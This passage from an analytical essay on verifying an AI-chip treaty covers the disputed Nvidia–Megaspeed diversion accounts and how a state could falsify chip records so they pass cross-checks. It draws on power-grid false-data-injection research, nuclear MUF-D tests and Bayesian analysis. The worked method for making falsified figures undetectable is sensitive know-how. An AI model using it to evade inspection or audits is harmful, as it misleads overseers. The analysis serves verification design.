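| Date | Statement by Nvidia or Huang | Account |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | There was no evidence of AI chip diversion | Senate Banking Committee |
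| November 2025 | Inventory checks had found everything where it should be | Stanciuc |
| December 2025 | Nvidia had checked more warehouses, which held the missing hardware | Stanciuc |
| April 2026 | Nvidia's market share in China had fallen to zero | Senate Banking Committee |
| By October 2026 | Nvidia had identified "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips | Grunewald |
| By November 2026 | Nvidia had "counted every one" | Grunewald |
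| 3 December 2026 | Smugglers were moving computers that contained Nvidia chips | NPR |

Nvidia has also given different impressions of when and why it stopped supplying Megaspeed. It now says it banned all sales and shipments in June 2025. In November 2025, it told Bloomberg that it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off, and that the answer was no. In mid-2026, according to a person familiar with the call, Nvidia's top lawyer told a White House official that the company had stopped doing business with Megaspeed because of bad publicity.

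These accounts don't strictly contradict one another, since Nvidia could have asked the government before June 2025 and acted anyway. But Stanciuc reports that Malaysian trade records list at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips entering the country for Megaspeed in November 2025, five months after the ban. Nvidia says that the Commerce Department has since allowed it to send Megaspeed parts and replacements. The chips could also have come from resellers. Nvidia sells most of its data centre chips through distributors and server makers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*, so a customer can still get chips after Nvidia itself stops selling to it.

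Huang and Nvidia dispute the most serious accusations. At the hearing, Warren accused Huang of lying to the public and to investors (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang answered that his statements had been truthful (Bell, 2026, *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*). He conceded that smuggling was happening but maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

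In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. He also said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them.

These are statements about belief, and several US export rules also depend on what a company knew about a chip's destination. According to Warren's letter, a company that ignores warning signs risks being treated as if it had known, and deliberately looking away can make the penalty worse. The rules therefore give a vendor some reason to investigate, but if it finds a problem, that knowledge can be used against it. A vendor's statement that it has "no evidence of diversion" may be true, but an inspector can learn very little from it unless the vendor also explains where it looked.

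A vendor can also be deceived. In another case, a buyer agreed to buy more than 7,000 Nvidia chips from Lenovo for about $160 million. Lenovo told The Wire China that it had made an ordinary domestic sale and that the buyer had falsified their identity and paperwork. Lenovo's books could show the correct number of chips and the correct price but a false customer.

The case is useful because the records that exposed the gap came from Malaysia and Indonesia, and neither the United States nor China controlled them. The audit should have been the most direct evidence, but it depended on what Megaspeed let Nvidia see and what Nvidia chose to report. The case did not involve a treaty declaration, and nobody has shown that a state arranged any of it.

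### Whether false accounts cost too much

A common reply to worries about falsified accounts is that falsifying them is too risky for large companies. Auditors compare sales with payments and deliveries. Tax authorities look for unpaid tax, investors sue when they lose money, and an employee who knows about the fraud can report it. Customers and suppliers also keep their own books, so a false sale has to match many other companies' records to go unnoticed.

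This is a good argument against large falsifications of Nvidia's total revenue. It also applies to some extent in China, where companies' tax records can reveal awkward facts. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs* reports that invoices from China's State Taxation Administration showed that Sharetronic, a Chinese server company, had obtained almost 300 servers containing banned Nvidia chips. The servers sold for $92 million.

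The argument is much weaker for the quantities that matter to a treaty. The 26,500 H100-equivalents that could pass MIRI's training limit in about eleven hours would cost about $660 million if they were H100s bought at $25,000 each. That is about 0.6% of Nvidia's $111 billion in revenue from AI computing in the first three quarters of its 2026 fiscal year. Auditors often start from a threshold of about 5% of profit when deciding which errors are large enough to matter. US regulators warn against relying on that threshold alone, and a deliberate misstatement can be illegal however small it is, but an ordinary audit is not designed to find every chip.

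Accurate revenue figures also don't show where the chips are. In the Megaspeed case, the main dispute is over where the chips went, not whether Nvidia sold them. Culper Research, a short seller that profits when Nvidia's shares fall, alleged that over 20% of Nvidia's AI computing revenue in fiscal 2026 still came from China. Even if that were true, Nvidia's worldwide total could be correct.

The argument is also weaker when the declaring state wants the accounts to be false, because that state runs the courts, tax office and securities regulator that are supposed to punish false accounts. Sceptics often cite section 13(b)(3) of the US Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1977. It can excuse a company from having to keep accurate books and maintain internal accounting controls when it is cooperating with a federal agency on national security.

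The exemption applies only if the head of the agency issues a specific written directive under presidential authority and sets out the facts that justify it. The directive expires after a year unless the agency head renews it in writing. Each agency head must also keep a file of these directives and send the intelligence committees of Congress a summary every year. In 2006, President George W. Bush gave the director of national intelligence the power to authorise such directives.

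The exemption covers only the duties on books and controls in section 13(b)(2). It doesn't suspend the rules against defrauding investors or the requirement to file periodic reports. A company could use it to disguise a secret purchase in its internal ledger, but it doesn't permit the company to publish false revenue. Prosecutors might decline to bring a case that another part of the government had caused, and the government can sometimes keep secret evidence out of a private lawsuit, but investors and employees could still expose the falsehood.

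The secrecy may matter more to a Chinese inspector than the exemption's limits. The summaries go to the intelligence committees, not the public, so the inspector cannot confirm that a US chip company isn't operating under a directive. An American inspector in China would have at least as much difficulty, since Huawei has no public shareholders and China's courts answer to the ruling party. The cost of lying is therefore much better evidence of what companies do on their own initiative than of what they would do on their government's orders.

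### When the data stop

China has suspended or restricted several kinds of economic data. Its National Bureau of Statistics stopped publishing the youth unemployment rate in August 2023, after the rate reached a record 21.3% in June. The bureau resumed publication in January 2024 using a method that excluded students, and reported a rate of 14.9% for December. It said it had needed to improve the statistics, and there is a reasonable case for leaving students out. But readers could no longer compare the new figures directly with the June record.

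Access to data can also narrow without an announcement that a series has ended. In 2023, Wind, a large Chinese data company, restricted what overseas subscribers could see about Chinese companies' registration and ownership. In August 2024, China's stock exchanges stopped publishing daily figures on foreign investors' net purchases through Hong Kong.

Published trade data can still omit some imports. From mid-2022 until at least 2025, Chinese customs listed no crude oil imports from Iran, which was under US sanctions. Companies that track tankers estimated that China was importing more than a million barrels of Iranian crude a day in 2025, much of it labelled as Malaysian. Traders may have falsified the paperwork before it reached customs, so the gap alone doesn't prove that Chinese officials changed the records.

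The same could happen to the records that researchers now use to find AI chips. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records to identify at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips that universities and research institutes had bought between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 shipments in trade data from other Asian countries and warned that its findings almost certainly understate the total. China could close its own procurement and tax records to foreigners, but not the records in Malaysia or India.

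Data often goes missing for commercial or practical reasons. Intel missed a $500 million sales target for its Gaudi AI chips in 2024, and Epoch AI found that the company appeared to have stopped reporting Gaudi revenue separately. A US government shutdown prevented officials from collecting prices in October 2025, so there is no ordinary inflation report for that month.

A treaty could reduce the ambiguity by listing, before it takes effect, the data series that each state must keep publishing. If a state stopped publishing one, it would have to give the inspector an explanation and a replacement, whatever its reason.

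## Falsified figures that pass every cross-check

A cross-check compares two or more channels to see whether they are consistent. It can catch a state that changes one record, unless the state also changes all the related records by matching amounts, which leaves them as consistent as the honest ones were. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) proved this for power grid meters in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, and the same algebra applies to chip counts.

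### Why matching changes leave no trace

The proof starts from a standard description of the reported data:

*z* = *Hx* + *e*

- *x* is the list of true quantities that the inspector wants to know, such as opening stock, production and exports.
- *z* is the list of reported figures, one for each channel.
- *H* is a grid of numbers that links the two. It has a row for each channel and a column for each true quantity, and each number is the amount by which that channel's figure rises when that quantity rises by one. A channel that reports production directly has a 1 in the production column. If every chip uses eight stacks of memory, a channel that reports memory use has an 8 there.
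- *e* is the list of honest errors, one for each channel.

The inspector looks for the quantities that best fit the reports, usually by weighted least squares. This method minimizes the squared gaps between the reports and the fitted values, giving more weight to precise channels. The resulting estimate is written *x̂*. A residual is the gap between a reported figure and the value that the fitted model predicts for it, so the list of residuals is *z* − *Hx̂*. If the residuals are larger than honest errors would plausibly produce, the inspector knows that something is wrong. This check needs more channels than unknown quantities, because otherwise the model can usually fit any set of reports perfectly.

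Now suppose that the state adds a false amount to each figure. Let *a* be the list of these amounts, and let *c* be the list of errors that the state wants to put into the inspector's estimate. If *a* = *Hc*, the inspector receives

*z* + *a* = *Hx* + *e* + *Hc* = *H*(*x* + *c*) + *e*

An honest state whose true quantities were *x* + *c* would have sent exactly these figures, given the same honest errors. The best fit therefore moves from *x̂* to *x̂* + *c*, and the new residuals are

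(*z* + *a*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*

The false amounts cancel, and every residual stays the same.

A better statistical test would not help, because an honest state whose true quantities were *x* + *c* would report the same figures, and the test would flag those too. The inspector needs something from outside the reports, such as a channel that the state can't alter or a good reason to think that *x* + *c* is implausible. In a longer version of the same paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) mention a proposal of the second kind, which uses prior knowledge of a grid's likely condition to detect false data.

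The result limits the state's choices. If ten channels depend on three quantities, the state can choose three errors freely, and *H* then determines the changes to all ten channels. Any other set of changes alters the residuals, though not always by enough for the inspector to notice.

### The same result in the stock equation

The stock equation from the start gives a simple example. Suppose a state made 450,000 chips last year but declares only 250,000, and lowers its declared closing stock by the same 200,000.

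| | True figure | Declared figure |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 600,000 | 600,000 |
| Production | 450,000 | 250,000 |
| Imports | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Exports | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Retirements | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Closing stock from the equation | 1,000,000 | 800,000 |
| Closing stock from the state's own count | 1,000,000 | 800,000 |

Both columns balance exactly. In the notation above, *c* is −200,000 for production and zero for everything else. The production report and the closing count each change one-for-one with production, so both fall by 200,000.

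The state can report next year's production accurately and its figures will still balance, as long as it keeps leaving the same 200,000 chips out of its counts.

More detailed reporting forces the state to change more records. If each chip uses eight stacks of memory, a state that hides 200,000 chips must also hide the use of 1.6 million stacks. That may be possible if the state controls the memory makers' records, but much harder if foreign companies supply the memory and keep their own records.

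### Three channels that agree on the wrong number

Honest errors in real data make falsification harder to detect, because the inspector expects the sources to disagree somewhat. Suppose a state has 1,000,000 chips but declares 800,000. The inspector has three other estimates, based on company revenue, packaging records and electricity use at data centres, and the state controls the data behind all three. Each estimate has a standard error of 120,000 chips, and the honest errors are independent.

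| Channel | Honest estimate | Falsified estimate | Residual in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1,070,000 | 870,000 | +70,000 |
| Packaging | 1,020,000 | 820,000 | +20,000 |
| Electricity | 910,000 | 710,000 | −90,000 |
| Mean | 1,000,000 | 800,000 | |

To test whether the channels agree, the inspector divides each residual by 120,000, squares it and adds the results. The total is 0.93 for both sets of estimates. With unfalsified estimates from three channels, the total would exceed 5.99 only 5% of the time, so the falsified estimates pass easily.

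The mean of three independent estimates has a standard error of 120,000/√3, or about 69,000. The inspector would therefore report a stock of 800,000 with a 95% interval of roughly 664,000 to 936,000, and would note that the declaration matches the estimate exactly. The true stock is 2.9 standard errors above the estimate. Honest errors alone would produce an underestimate this large only about once in 500 times.

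The state could multiply each honest estimate by 0.8 instead of subtracting 200,000. The mean would again be 800,000, but the residuals would shrink by a fifth, so the falsified channels would agree slightly better than the honest ones.

The standard error of 69,000 covers only the honest errors. A fourth channel outside the state's control would still tend to give about 1,000,000.

### Tests on power grids

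A power grid's control centre estimates the condition of the whole grid from meters on power lines and at buses, the points where lines meet. Engineers already had several methods for finding faulty meters, and some could handle groups of related faults. Liu and colleagues found that all these methods detected problems by the size of the residuals, so none could detect a change of the form *a* = *Hc*.

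They simulated such changes on five standard test grids with 9 to 300 buses. The largest grid had 1,122 meters, but an attacker could usually put a chosen error into one estimated quantity by changing only 10 of them, because each quantity affects only a small part of the grid. An attacker who controlled a random set of meters needed many more. With 30% of the meters, an undetectable change was possible about 60% of the time on the 300-bus grid and about 10% on the 118-bus grid.

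Liu and colleagues used a simplified model in which the readings depend linearly on the grid's condition. Real alternating-current grids are nonlinear, and so are some chip data, since revenue is the number of chips multiplied by their price. But the principle also applies to nonlinear data. If an honest state could have reported a set of figures, a consistency test gives no grounds for rejecting them.

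Xiao and Weng tested the principle on the full nonlinear equations in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (February 2026). They simulated six grids with 14 to 200 buses, using real demand data from Pittsburgh and adding random measurement errors of 2%. For each grid, they generated 1,440 sets of readings, and then false readings that nearly obeyed the same physical laws.

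Xiao and Weng tried two detectors. One was the chi-squared test from the three-channel example, which is the standard test on the sum of squared residuals. The other was a machine-learning detector that learns what normal readings look like and flags any reading it can't reproduce well. They set both to flag about 5% of honest readings, so about 95% should pass. The table gives the share of false readings that passed.

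| Size of the false change | Passed the chi-squared test | Passed the learned detector |
|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of standard | 97.0% | 98.4% |
| Half of standard | 96.3% | 97.8% |
| Standard | 95.1% | 96.9% |
| Twice standard | 93.6% | 95.7% |
| Three times standard | 92.4% | 94.6% |

At the standard size, the chi-squared test flagged 4.9% of the false readings, almost exactly its false-alarm rate for honest ones, so an alarm gave the operator almost no information about whether the data were false. Even for the largest change, the test flagged only 7.6%. The learned detector did worse at every size. Xiao and Weng attribute this to the fact that it doesn't use the physical equations directly.

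In these tests, an attacker could produce the false readings using past readings and the general form of the physical laws, without exact knowledge of the grid. The false data was easier to detect when the attacker had fewer past readings or controlled fewer meters. On the 14-bus grid, the share of false data that passed fell slowly at first as the attacker controlled fewer meters, then dropped sharply.

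These are simulations of power grids, so the percentages don't apply to chip counts. A state also has far fewer past chip reports to learn from than 1,440 sets of readings. But the links between chip records are much simpler than the equations for alternating current, and the state already knows many of them from its own industry.

### How nuclear inspectors test for falsification

Nuclear inspectors have worked on this problem for decades. Avenhaus (1981), in *Nuclear Material Accountancy and Data verification (The MUF-D-Problem)*, describes the basic procedure. The operator of a nuclear plant produces all the data for the material balance, and inspectors check them against independent measurements. If the two sets don't differ significantly, the inspectors use the operator's data to work out whether any material is missing.

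Avenhaus, Beedgen and Neu (1980), in *Verification of Nuclear Material Balances*, studied this procedure at a West German plant that made fuel from highly enriched uranium. An operator who wants to divert material has two basic options: leave the data alone and hope that measurement error hides the loss, or falsify the data so that the balance "evens up", as the state did in the stock equation above.

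The inspectors use two statistics. MUF ("material unaccounted for") is the amount that should be in the plant according to the books minus the amount the operator finds there. D is the difference between the operator's figures and the inspectors' measurements. Inspectors usually remeasure only a sample of items, so they scale up the differences in the sample to estimate D for the whole plant.

Let *d* be the amount of material that the operator diverted and *f* the amount by which the operator falsified the balance. The operator's balance and the inspector's own balance are then

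operator's balance = *d* − *f* + operator's error

inspector's balance = *d* + inspector's error

If the operator falsifies the full amount, *f* equals *d* and the operator's balance is zero on average, but the inspector's balance still contains the loss. D equals the operator's balance (MUF) minus the inspector's, so MUF − D equals the inspector's balance.

| Statistic | What it compares | Average value |
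|---|---|---|
| MUF | The operator's books with the operator's own count | *d* − *f* |
| D | The operator's figures with the inspector's | −*f* |
| MUF-D | The balance after correction with the inspector's measurements | *d* |

The last line explains why MUF-D is useful. Its average is the amount diverted, however much the operator falsified.

Avenhaus and colleagues give an example in which 5 kg is missing, MUF has a standard deviation of 2.9 kg and the false-alarm rate is 5%. Under their assumptions, the MUF test alone would detect the loss about 53% of the time if the operator falsified no data. If the operator falsified its data to hide the full 5 kg, the test would raise an alarm only 5% of the time, the same rate as if nothing were missing.

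MUF-D does better against falsification, but how much better depends on the precision of the inspector's measurements. It would detect the loss about 19% of the time if D had a standard deviation of 7.3 kg, and 56% of the time if more precise measurements reduced that to 4 kg.

Another advantage of MUF-D is that it does not depend on the operator's systematic error. A suspect operator can exaggerate the uncertainty of its own measurements to make a large MUF look like measurement error, and inspectors may find this hard to disprove. The exaggeration does not help the operator under MUF-D. Under a similar test, a chip company would gain nothing by claiming that its stock records were accurate only to within 10%.

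If inspectors relied on the D test alone, an operator could divert material without falsifying anything, and the test would raise an alarm no more often than it would for an honest operator. Inspectors therefore need some version of both comparisons.

All of this depends on the inspector's own measurements. If the inspector instead copies readings from the operator's instruments, or counts chips only in rooms the state has prepared, the same falsification can enter both balances. Both would then average *d* − *f*, so D would average zero and MUF-D would be no better than MUF.

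### Choosing between two statistical tests

Inspectors who have both sets of measurements must still decide how to combine them. *The Use of (D,MUF) and Maximum-Likelihood Methods for Detecting Falsification and Diversion* (Goldman and Beedgen, 1982) compares two methods. The (D,MUF) test checks the two statistics separately and raises an alarm if either is too large in the suspicious direction. The likelihood-ratio test uses the operator's and inspector's balances together to measure how much better the data fit the most plausible combination of diversion and falsification than they fit the assumption that the operator is honest.

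In the paper's first example, the operator's balance shows 1 kg missing and the inspector's shows 3 kg missing. Each balance has a standard error of 1 kg, and both tests have a false-alarm rate of 5%. The (D,MUF) test raises no alarm. The operator's 1 kg is only one standard error from zero, and the 2 kg difference between the balances is only about 1.4 standard errors, because the difference includes both parties' errors.

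The likelihood-ratio test does raise an alarm. A diversion of 3 kg with 2 kg of falsification would explain the two balances perfectly, whereas if the operator were honest, the balances would have to be off by one and three standard errors at once. The test's score is 1² + 3² = 10, well above the threshold of about 4.4. This seems the better result, since a loss of three standard errors in the inspector's own balance should be hard to ignore.

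Goldman and Beedgen's second example reverses the result. The operator's balance shows 3 kg missing, but the inspector's shows 3 kg too much. The (D,MUF) test raises an alarm because the operator's balance is so large. The likelihood-ratio test doesn't, because an operator hiding a loss would report less missing than the inspector found. They thought this case was possibly a concern, but probably less of one than the first. An inspector would still want to know why the two balances were 6 kg apart.

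They also calculated how often each test would detect a diversion. The table shows their results for a 3 kg diversion when the operator's standard error is 1 kg.

| Amount falsified | (D,MUF), inspector's error 1 kg | Likelihood ratio, inspector's error 1 kg | (D,MUF), inspector's error 4 kg | Likelihood ratio, inspector's error 4 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 kg | 85% | 99% | 74% | 83% |
| 1 kg | 53% | 94% | 39% | 53% |
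| 2 kg | 38% | 88% | 18% | 24% |
| 3 kg | 62% | 85% | 16% | 13% |

With equally precise measurements, the likelihood-ratio test is better in every row. The (D,MUF) test is weakest when the operator falsifies 2 kg of the 3 kg, because this splits the evidence between two statistics and neither is likely to reach its threshold.

The inspector's precision matters more than the choice of test. When the operator falsifies the full amount, quadrupling the inspector's error reduces the likelihood-ratio test's detection rate from 85% to 13%. The (D,MUF) test then does slightly better, at 16%, but neither rate would be much of a deterrent.

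### When the inspector checks only a sample

Detection rates like these can be overstated if the inspector remeasures only some of the items. *Notes on the MUF-D statistic*, a later paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, points out that falsification widens the spread of D and MUF-D, because the result then depends on which items the inspector happens to choose. The statistics may also stop following a normal distribution. Inspectors who assume a normal distribution and use the spread for honest data can then get detection probabilities that are "far too optimistic".

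Suppose a state has 100 data centres and leaves 40,000 chips out of its figures at each of five, for a total of 200,000. An inspector counts the chips at ten randomly chosen sites and multiplies the total discrepancy by ten. This estimate is right on average, but a single inspection can be far off. There is a 58% chance that the sample contains none of the five sites and the inspector finds nothing missing. There is a 34% chance that it contains exactly one, and the inspector then estimates that 400,000 chips are missing.

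Suppose also that unintentional counting errors give the scaled-up discrepancy a standard deviation of 50,000. An inspector who set a 5% false-alarm rate and assumed the discrepancy was normally distributed around 200,000 would expect to detect the falsification 99% of the time. The actual detection rate is about 45%, which includes false alarms in samples that missed all five sites.

If the operator spread the same shortfall evenly across all 100 sites, this sampling problem would disappear, but each site would be off by only 2,000 chips, which small counting errors could hide. Inspectors therefore have to plan for both a few large falsifications and many small ones. This is why Avenhaus and colleagues treat the choice of sample as a game between the operator and the inspector.

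### What imperfect coordination leaves visible

One objection is that no real state could falsify its records this well, because it would need to know how the inspector's model links the channels and get many people in different organisations to make matching changes. Bi and Zhang (2016), in *Graph-based Cyber Security Analysis of State Estimation in Smart Power Grid*, agree that undetectable changes generally need a "high level of coordination". Liu and colleagues add that a grid's layout changes often, that power companies guard the details, and that experienced operators might notice something odd even when the residuals look normal.

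The objection is strongest for large and detailed sets of records. A state that hides 200,000 chips may have to alter production logs, shipping papers, invoices and electricity bills, and keep them consistent for years. Anyone involved could make a mistake or tell somebody. The inspector can also ask for a kind of record that the state didn't expect to hand over. This adds a row to *H*, and the state has to produce another matching figure, perhaps at short notice.

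But a state has advantages that someone breaking into a power grid lacks. It already controls the reporting channel and can give orders to the people who keep the records. It also knows much of *H* without seeing the inspector's model, because anyone in the industry knows roughly how much memory a chip uses. And it may need to falsify only a few records. Sanjab, Saad and Başar (2018), in *Graph-Theoretic Framework for Unified Analysis of Observability and Data Injection Attacks*, studied a 14-bus grid with 17 measurements and found that the smallest undetectable change involved only two of them. A treaty that relied on a few national totals could be just as easy to satisfy with false data.

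The false changes don't have to be perfectly coordinated either. Any set of them can be written as *a* = *Hc* + *t*, where *t* is the mismatch with the inspector's model. Liu and colleagues show in the 2011 paper that *t* can increase the overall size of the residuals by no more than its own size. If the mismatch is small compared with ordinary measurement error, the inspector probably won't notice it.

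In the three-channel example, suppose the state lowers the revenue and packaging estimates by 200,000 each, but the officials who keep the electricity records refuse to cooperate. The three estimates become 870,000, 820,000 and 910,000. They are closer together than the honest estimates were, because the honest electricity estimate happened to be low, so the inspector sees nothing unusual. Their mean is about 867,000, so the inspector misses about 133,000 chips.

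That was only partly bad luck for the inspector. Over many repetitions with different honest errors, the chi-squared test would detect this mismatch about 21% of the time. If each channel had a standard error of 40,000 instead of 120,000, the test would detect it about 96% of the time. More precise channels can't expose a perfectly matched falsification, but they force the state to match its changes much more closely.

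Repeated checks can help in a similar way. If the same mismatch appears in nine reporting periods and the honest errors are independent across periods, averaging the nine reduces each channel's standard error from 120,000 to 40,000. The improvement is smaller if the honest errors persist, as they would if the inspector used the same wrong price every time.

Even a clear mismatch doesn't show which record is false. The chi-squared test would be just as likely to raise an alarm if the state had falsified only the electricity estimate. In both cases, two channels agree and the third differs by about 200,000 on average. An inspector who sided with the majority would be right in only one of them, so when the residual is large, it is sensible to find out who controls each channel before discarding any.

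## How much agreement among estimates proves

If every channel agrees with a declaration, the inspector has strong evidence that it is honest, provided the channels err independently. Suppose each channel agrees with an honest declaration 90% of the time and with a false one 20% of the time. Each agreement then divides the odds of a violation by 4.5, and three agreements divide them by about 91, because all three channels would have to err separately to agree with a false declaration.

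This reasoning fails if a single hidden cause could have produced all three agreements among the estimates. The earlier formula for correlated errors showed how a shared cause makes an average less reliable. Bayes' rule is the right tool for a yes-or-no question, such as whether a state has broken the treaty. It multiplies the initial probability of each explanation by the probability that the explanation would produce the evidence, then compares the results.

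### The identity parade

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) applies Bayes' rule to measurements with a "hidden failure state", a rare condition in which the result no longer depends on the truth. Its main example is a police identity parade, in which witnesses try to pick out a criminal from a line of six people.

Gunn and colleagues drew on experiments in which 52% of witnesses picked the culprit when he was present, and 80% picked somebody when he was absent. If the witnesses who pick somebody when the culprit is absent choose at random, an innocent suspect gets picked about 13.3% of the time. An identity parade can also be biased, for instance because only the suspect fits the description, and Gunn and colleagues assumed that witnesses then pick the suspect 90% of the time, whether or not he is guilty.

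Let *b* be the chance that the parade is biased. If the suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent at the start, then after *n* witnesses have all picked him:

probability of guilt = [(1 − *b*)0.52ⁿ + *b*0.9ⁿ] / [(1 − *b*)(0.52ⁿ + 0.133ⁿ) + 2*b*0.9ⁿ]

| Unanimous witnesses | Parade never biased | Biased 1 time in 10,000 | Biased 1 time in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.6% | 79.6% | 78.8% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 93.8% |
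| 5 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 88.0% |
| 10 | 99.9999% | 97.7% | 58.5% |

If there is a 1% chance of bias, the probability of guilt is highest when three witnesses agree, and it never reaches 95% no matter how many more do. If the chance of bias is 0.01%, the probability is highest with five witnesses, and ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

Witnesses have poor memories, so ten of them at a fair identity parade would all pick a guilty man only about once in 700 times. At a biased parade, all ten would identify the suspect about 35% of the time. Even a rare bias therefore becomes a serious rival explanation for a long run of agreement.

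The model assumes that an identity parade is either fair or badly biased, and that a biased parade affects every witness. Gunn and colleagues warn that if bias varied continuously, the result would depend heavily on how common each degree of bias was. They also suspect that real parades are biased more than 1% of the time.

### The same calculation for a chip declaration

A declaration has three possible explanations: the state is complying, it is cheating but has not falsified its records, or it is cheating and has falsified them. This example assumes a 10% chance of a violation before any checks, and a 30% chance that a violator has coordinated falsification in place. It also assumes that the state controls all the channels. The inputs below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

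| Explanation | Initial probability | Chance that each channel agrees |
|---|---|---|
| The state is honest | 90% | 0.9 |
| It cheats but doesn't falsify | 7% | 0.2 |
| It cheats and falsifies | 3% | 0.95 |

If three channels agree with the declaration, the weights of the three explanations are:

- honest: 0.90 × 0.9³ = 0.6561
- cheating without falsification: 0.07 × 0.2³ = 0.0006
- cheating with falsification: 0.03 × 0.95³ = 0.0257

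The two kinds of cheating make up 0.0263 of a total of 0.6824, so the chance of a violation is about 3.9%. An inspector who ignored falsification would give all cheating a weight of 0.10 × 0.2³ = 0.0008 and put the chance at 0.12%, about 30 times too low.

Three estimates that agree nearly rule out cheating without falsified data, but the chance that the state is falsifying data has risen slightly, from 3% to 3.8%. Almost all the remaining doubt is about cheating with falsified data, which channels the state controls are worst at detecting.

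Further agreement slightly raises the chance of a violation, to about 5.4% after ten agreeing channels. The 30% figure is the hardest input to justify, so the next table varies it and keeps the others fixed.

| Chance that a violator falsifies | Violation, after 3 agreeing channels | Violation, after 10 agreeing channels |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.12% | 0.000003% |
| 1% | 0.25% | 0.19% |
| 10% | 1.4% | 1.9% |
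| 30% | 3.9% | 5.4% |
| 60% | 7.3% | 10.3% |
| 100% | 11.6% | 16.0% |

The biggest change is between the first two rows. If falsification is impossible, the chance of a violation after ten channels agree is about one in 31 million. If one violator in a hundred falsifies, it is about one in 500. If 60% of violators falsify, the chance is slightly higher than it was before the inspector looked at any data.

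### Why the doubt has a floor

Two separate effects are at work in these numbers. To isolate the first, suppose that falsified channels agree with the declaration exactly as often as honest ones, 90% of the time. The chance of a violation is then 3.3% after three agreeing channels, 3.2% after ten and still 3.2% after a thousand. In general, if *v* is the initial chance of a violation and *q* is the chance that a violator falsifies, the floor is:

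floor = *vq* / (1 − *v* + *vq*)

Extra controlled channels can't lower this probability, because they no longer distinguish an honest state from a falsifying one. If a treaty party would cut its own chips only when the chance of violation was below 1%, *q* would have to be below about 9%. Otherwise, no amount of controlled data would be enough.

Dietrich and List (2004) proved a similar result about courts in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, a large enough jury is almost certain to reach the right verdict if jurors vote independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. But real jurors all hear the same evidence. If the wind blew an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, it would mislead a thousand jurors as easily as twelve. Adding jurors brings the verdict closer to the best reading of the evidence, which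 may still be wrong. If the probability of guilt starts at 50% and the evidence points the right way 90% of the time, even a unanimous jury of ten million can't raise that probability above 90%.

Analysts who all start from Nvidia's accounts are like jurors who all hear the same evidence. They may also follow one another, and *Informative Jury Disagreement* (2026) finds that this further weakens a consensus. The more jurors agree, the more likely it is that some of them followed the rest, so beyond some point extra votes to convict add almost no evidence of guilt.

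The floor depends on the falsification being good. If falsified channels agreed only 85% of the time, because officials made mistakes in matching the records, the chance of a violation would be 2.8% after three agreements and 1.8% after ten, and it would keep falling. Gunn and colleagues found something similar when they let a measurement keep a little of its accuracy in the failure state: confidence first dropped, then slowly rose back towards certainty. I expect few treaties would have enough channels for that slow recovery to help much.

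### When agreement is too close

The second effect is that unusually close agreement can itself be a warning. It explains the rise from 3.9% to 5.4%, and it comes entirely from the assumption that falsified channels agree more often than honest ones, 95% of the time instead of 90%. An honest state with ten channels should expect about one to disagree by accident. With the original inputs, the chance of a violation depends on the number that agree as follows:

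| Channels that agree, out of 10 | Chance of a violation |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5.4% |
| 9 | 2.6% |
| 8 | 1.3% |
| 7 | 0.7% |
| 6 | 4.0% |
| 5 | 58% |

A few disagreements among the estimates are reassuring, because a party that falsified its data would probably have avoided them. With more than a few, cheating without falsifying the data becomes the more likely explanation. The exact number at which this shift happens means little, since it depends on invented inputs.

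Inspectors can use the sum of squared residuals from the three-channel example to test whether estimates agree too closely. They normally check whether the sum is too large, but a very small sum is also suspicious. With three honest channels, it should fall below about 0.10 only 5% of the time. Estimates of 773,000, 800,000 and 827,000, each with a standard error of 120,000, would give a sum just below that threshold. Statisticians have long argued over Gregor Mendel's pea-breeding results because they match his theory more closely than chance would usually produce.

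State statistics can also look too regular. Nakamura, Steinsson and Liu (2016), in *Are Chinese Growth and Inflation Too Smooth?*, estimated China's growth and inflation from how household spending patterns change as people get richer. They concluded that the official figures were a smoothed version of reality. In the 2000s, for example, official inflation rose, but they estimated that true inflation was higher still. This is evidence that the figures were wrong, but smoothness alone can't show that anyone meant to deceive.

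Close agreement among chip estimates often has an innocent cause. For example, Epoch AI changed its price assumptions partly because of Jensen Huang's shipment figure. An inspector who finds three estimates suspiciously close should therefore first look for a common source.

A careful falsifier can also avoid the warning by keeping the scatter that honest estimates would show, as did the state that subtracted 200,000 chips from every estimate. But it would still benefit from the floor.

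In *When Consensus Acquits*, Dewan studies how a court can defend itself against this kind of adversary. The Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Jewish law, acquitted a defendant if all its judges voted to convict. Gunn and colleagues justified the rule as a guard against accidental bias, while Dewan considers a ruler who deliberately captures the court. The easiest way for the ruler to guarantee a conviction is to order every judge to vote for it, so one dissenting vote is a sign that the judges were free.

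The rule stops working if the ruler can easily order one judge to dissent. Dewan argues that the Sanhedrin made this harder by recording each judge's reasons and reconsidering the case overnight, which gave a false dissenter time to confess. An inspector could similarly ask the state to explain each mismatch and check the explanation against invoices or delivery notes. Simply rewarding mismatches would penalise honest states for keeping good records and encourage dishonest ones to add a few errors.

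### Whether suspicion can ever be refuted

An honest state could fairly object that the inspector will suspect clumsy cheating if its records disagree and skilful cheating if they agree. It seems that nothing the state reports could count in its favour.

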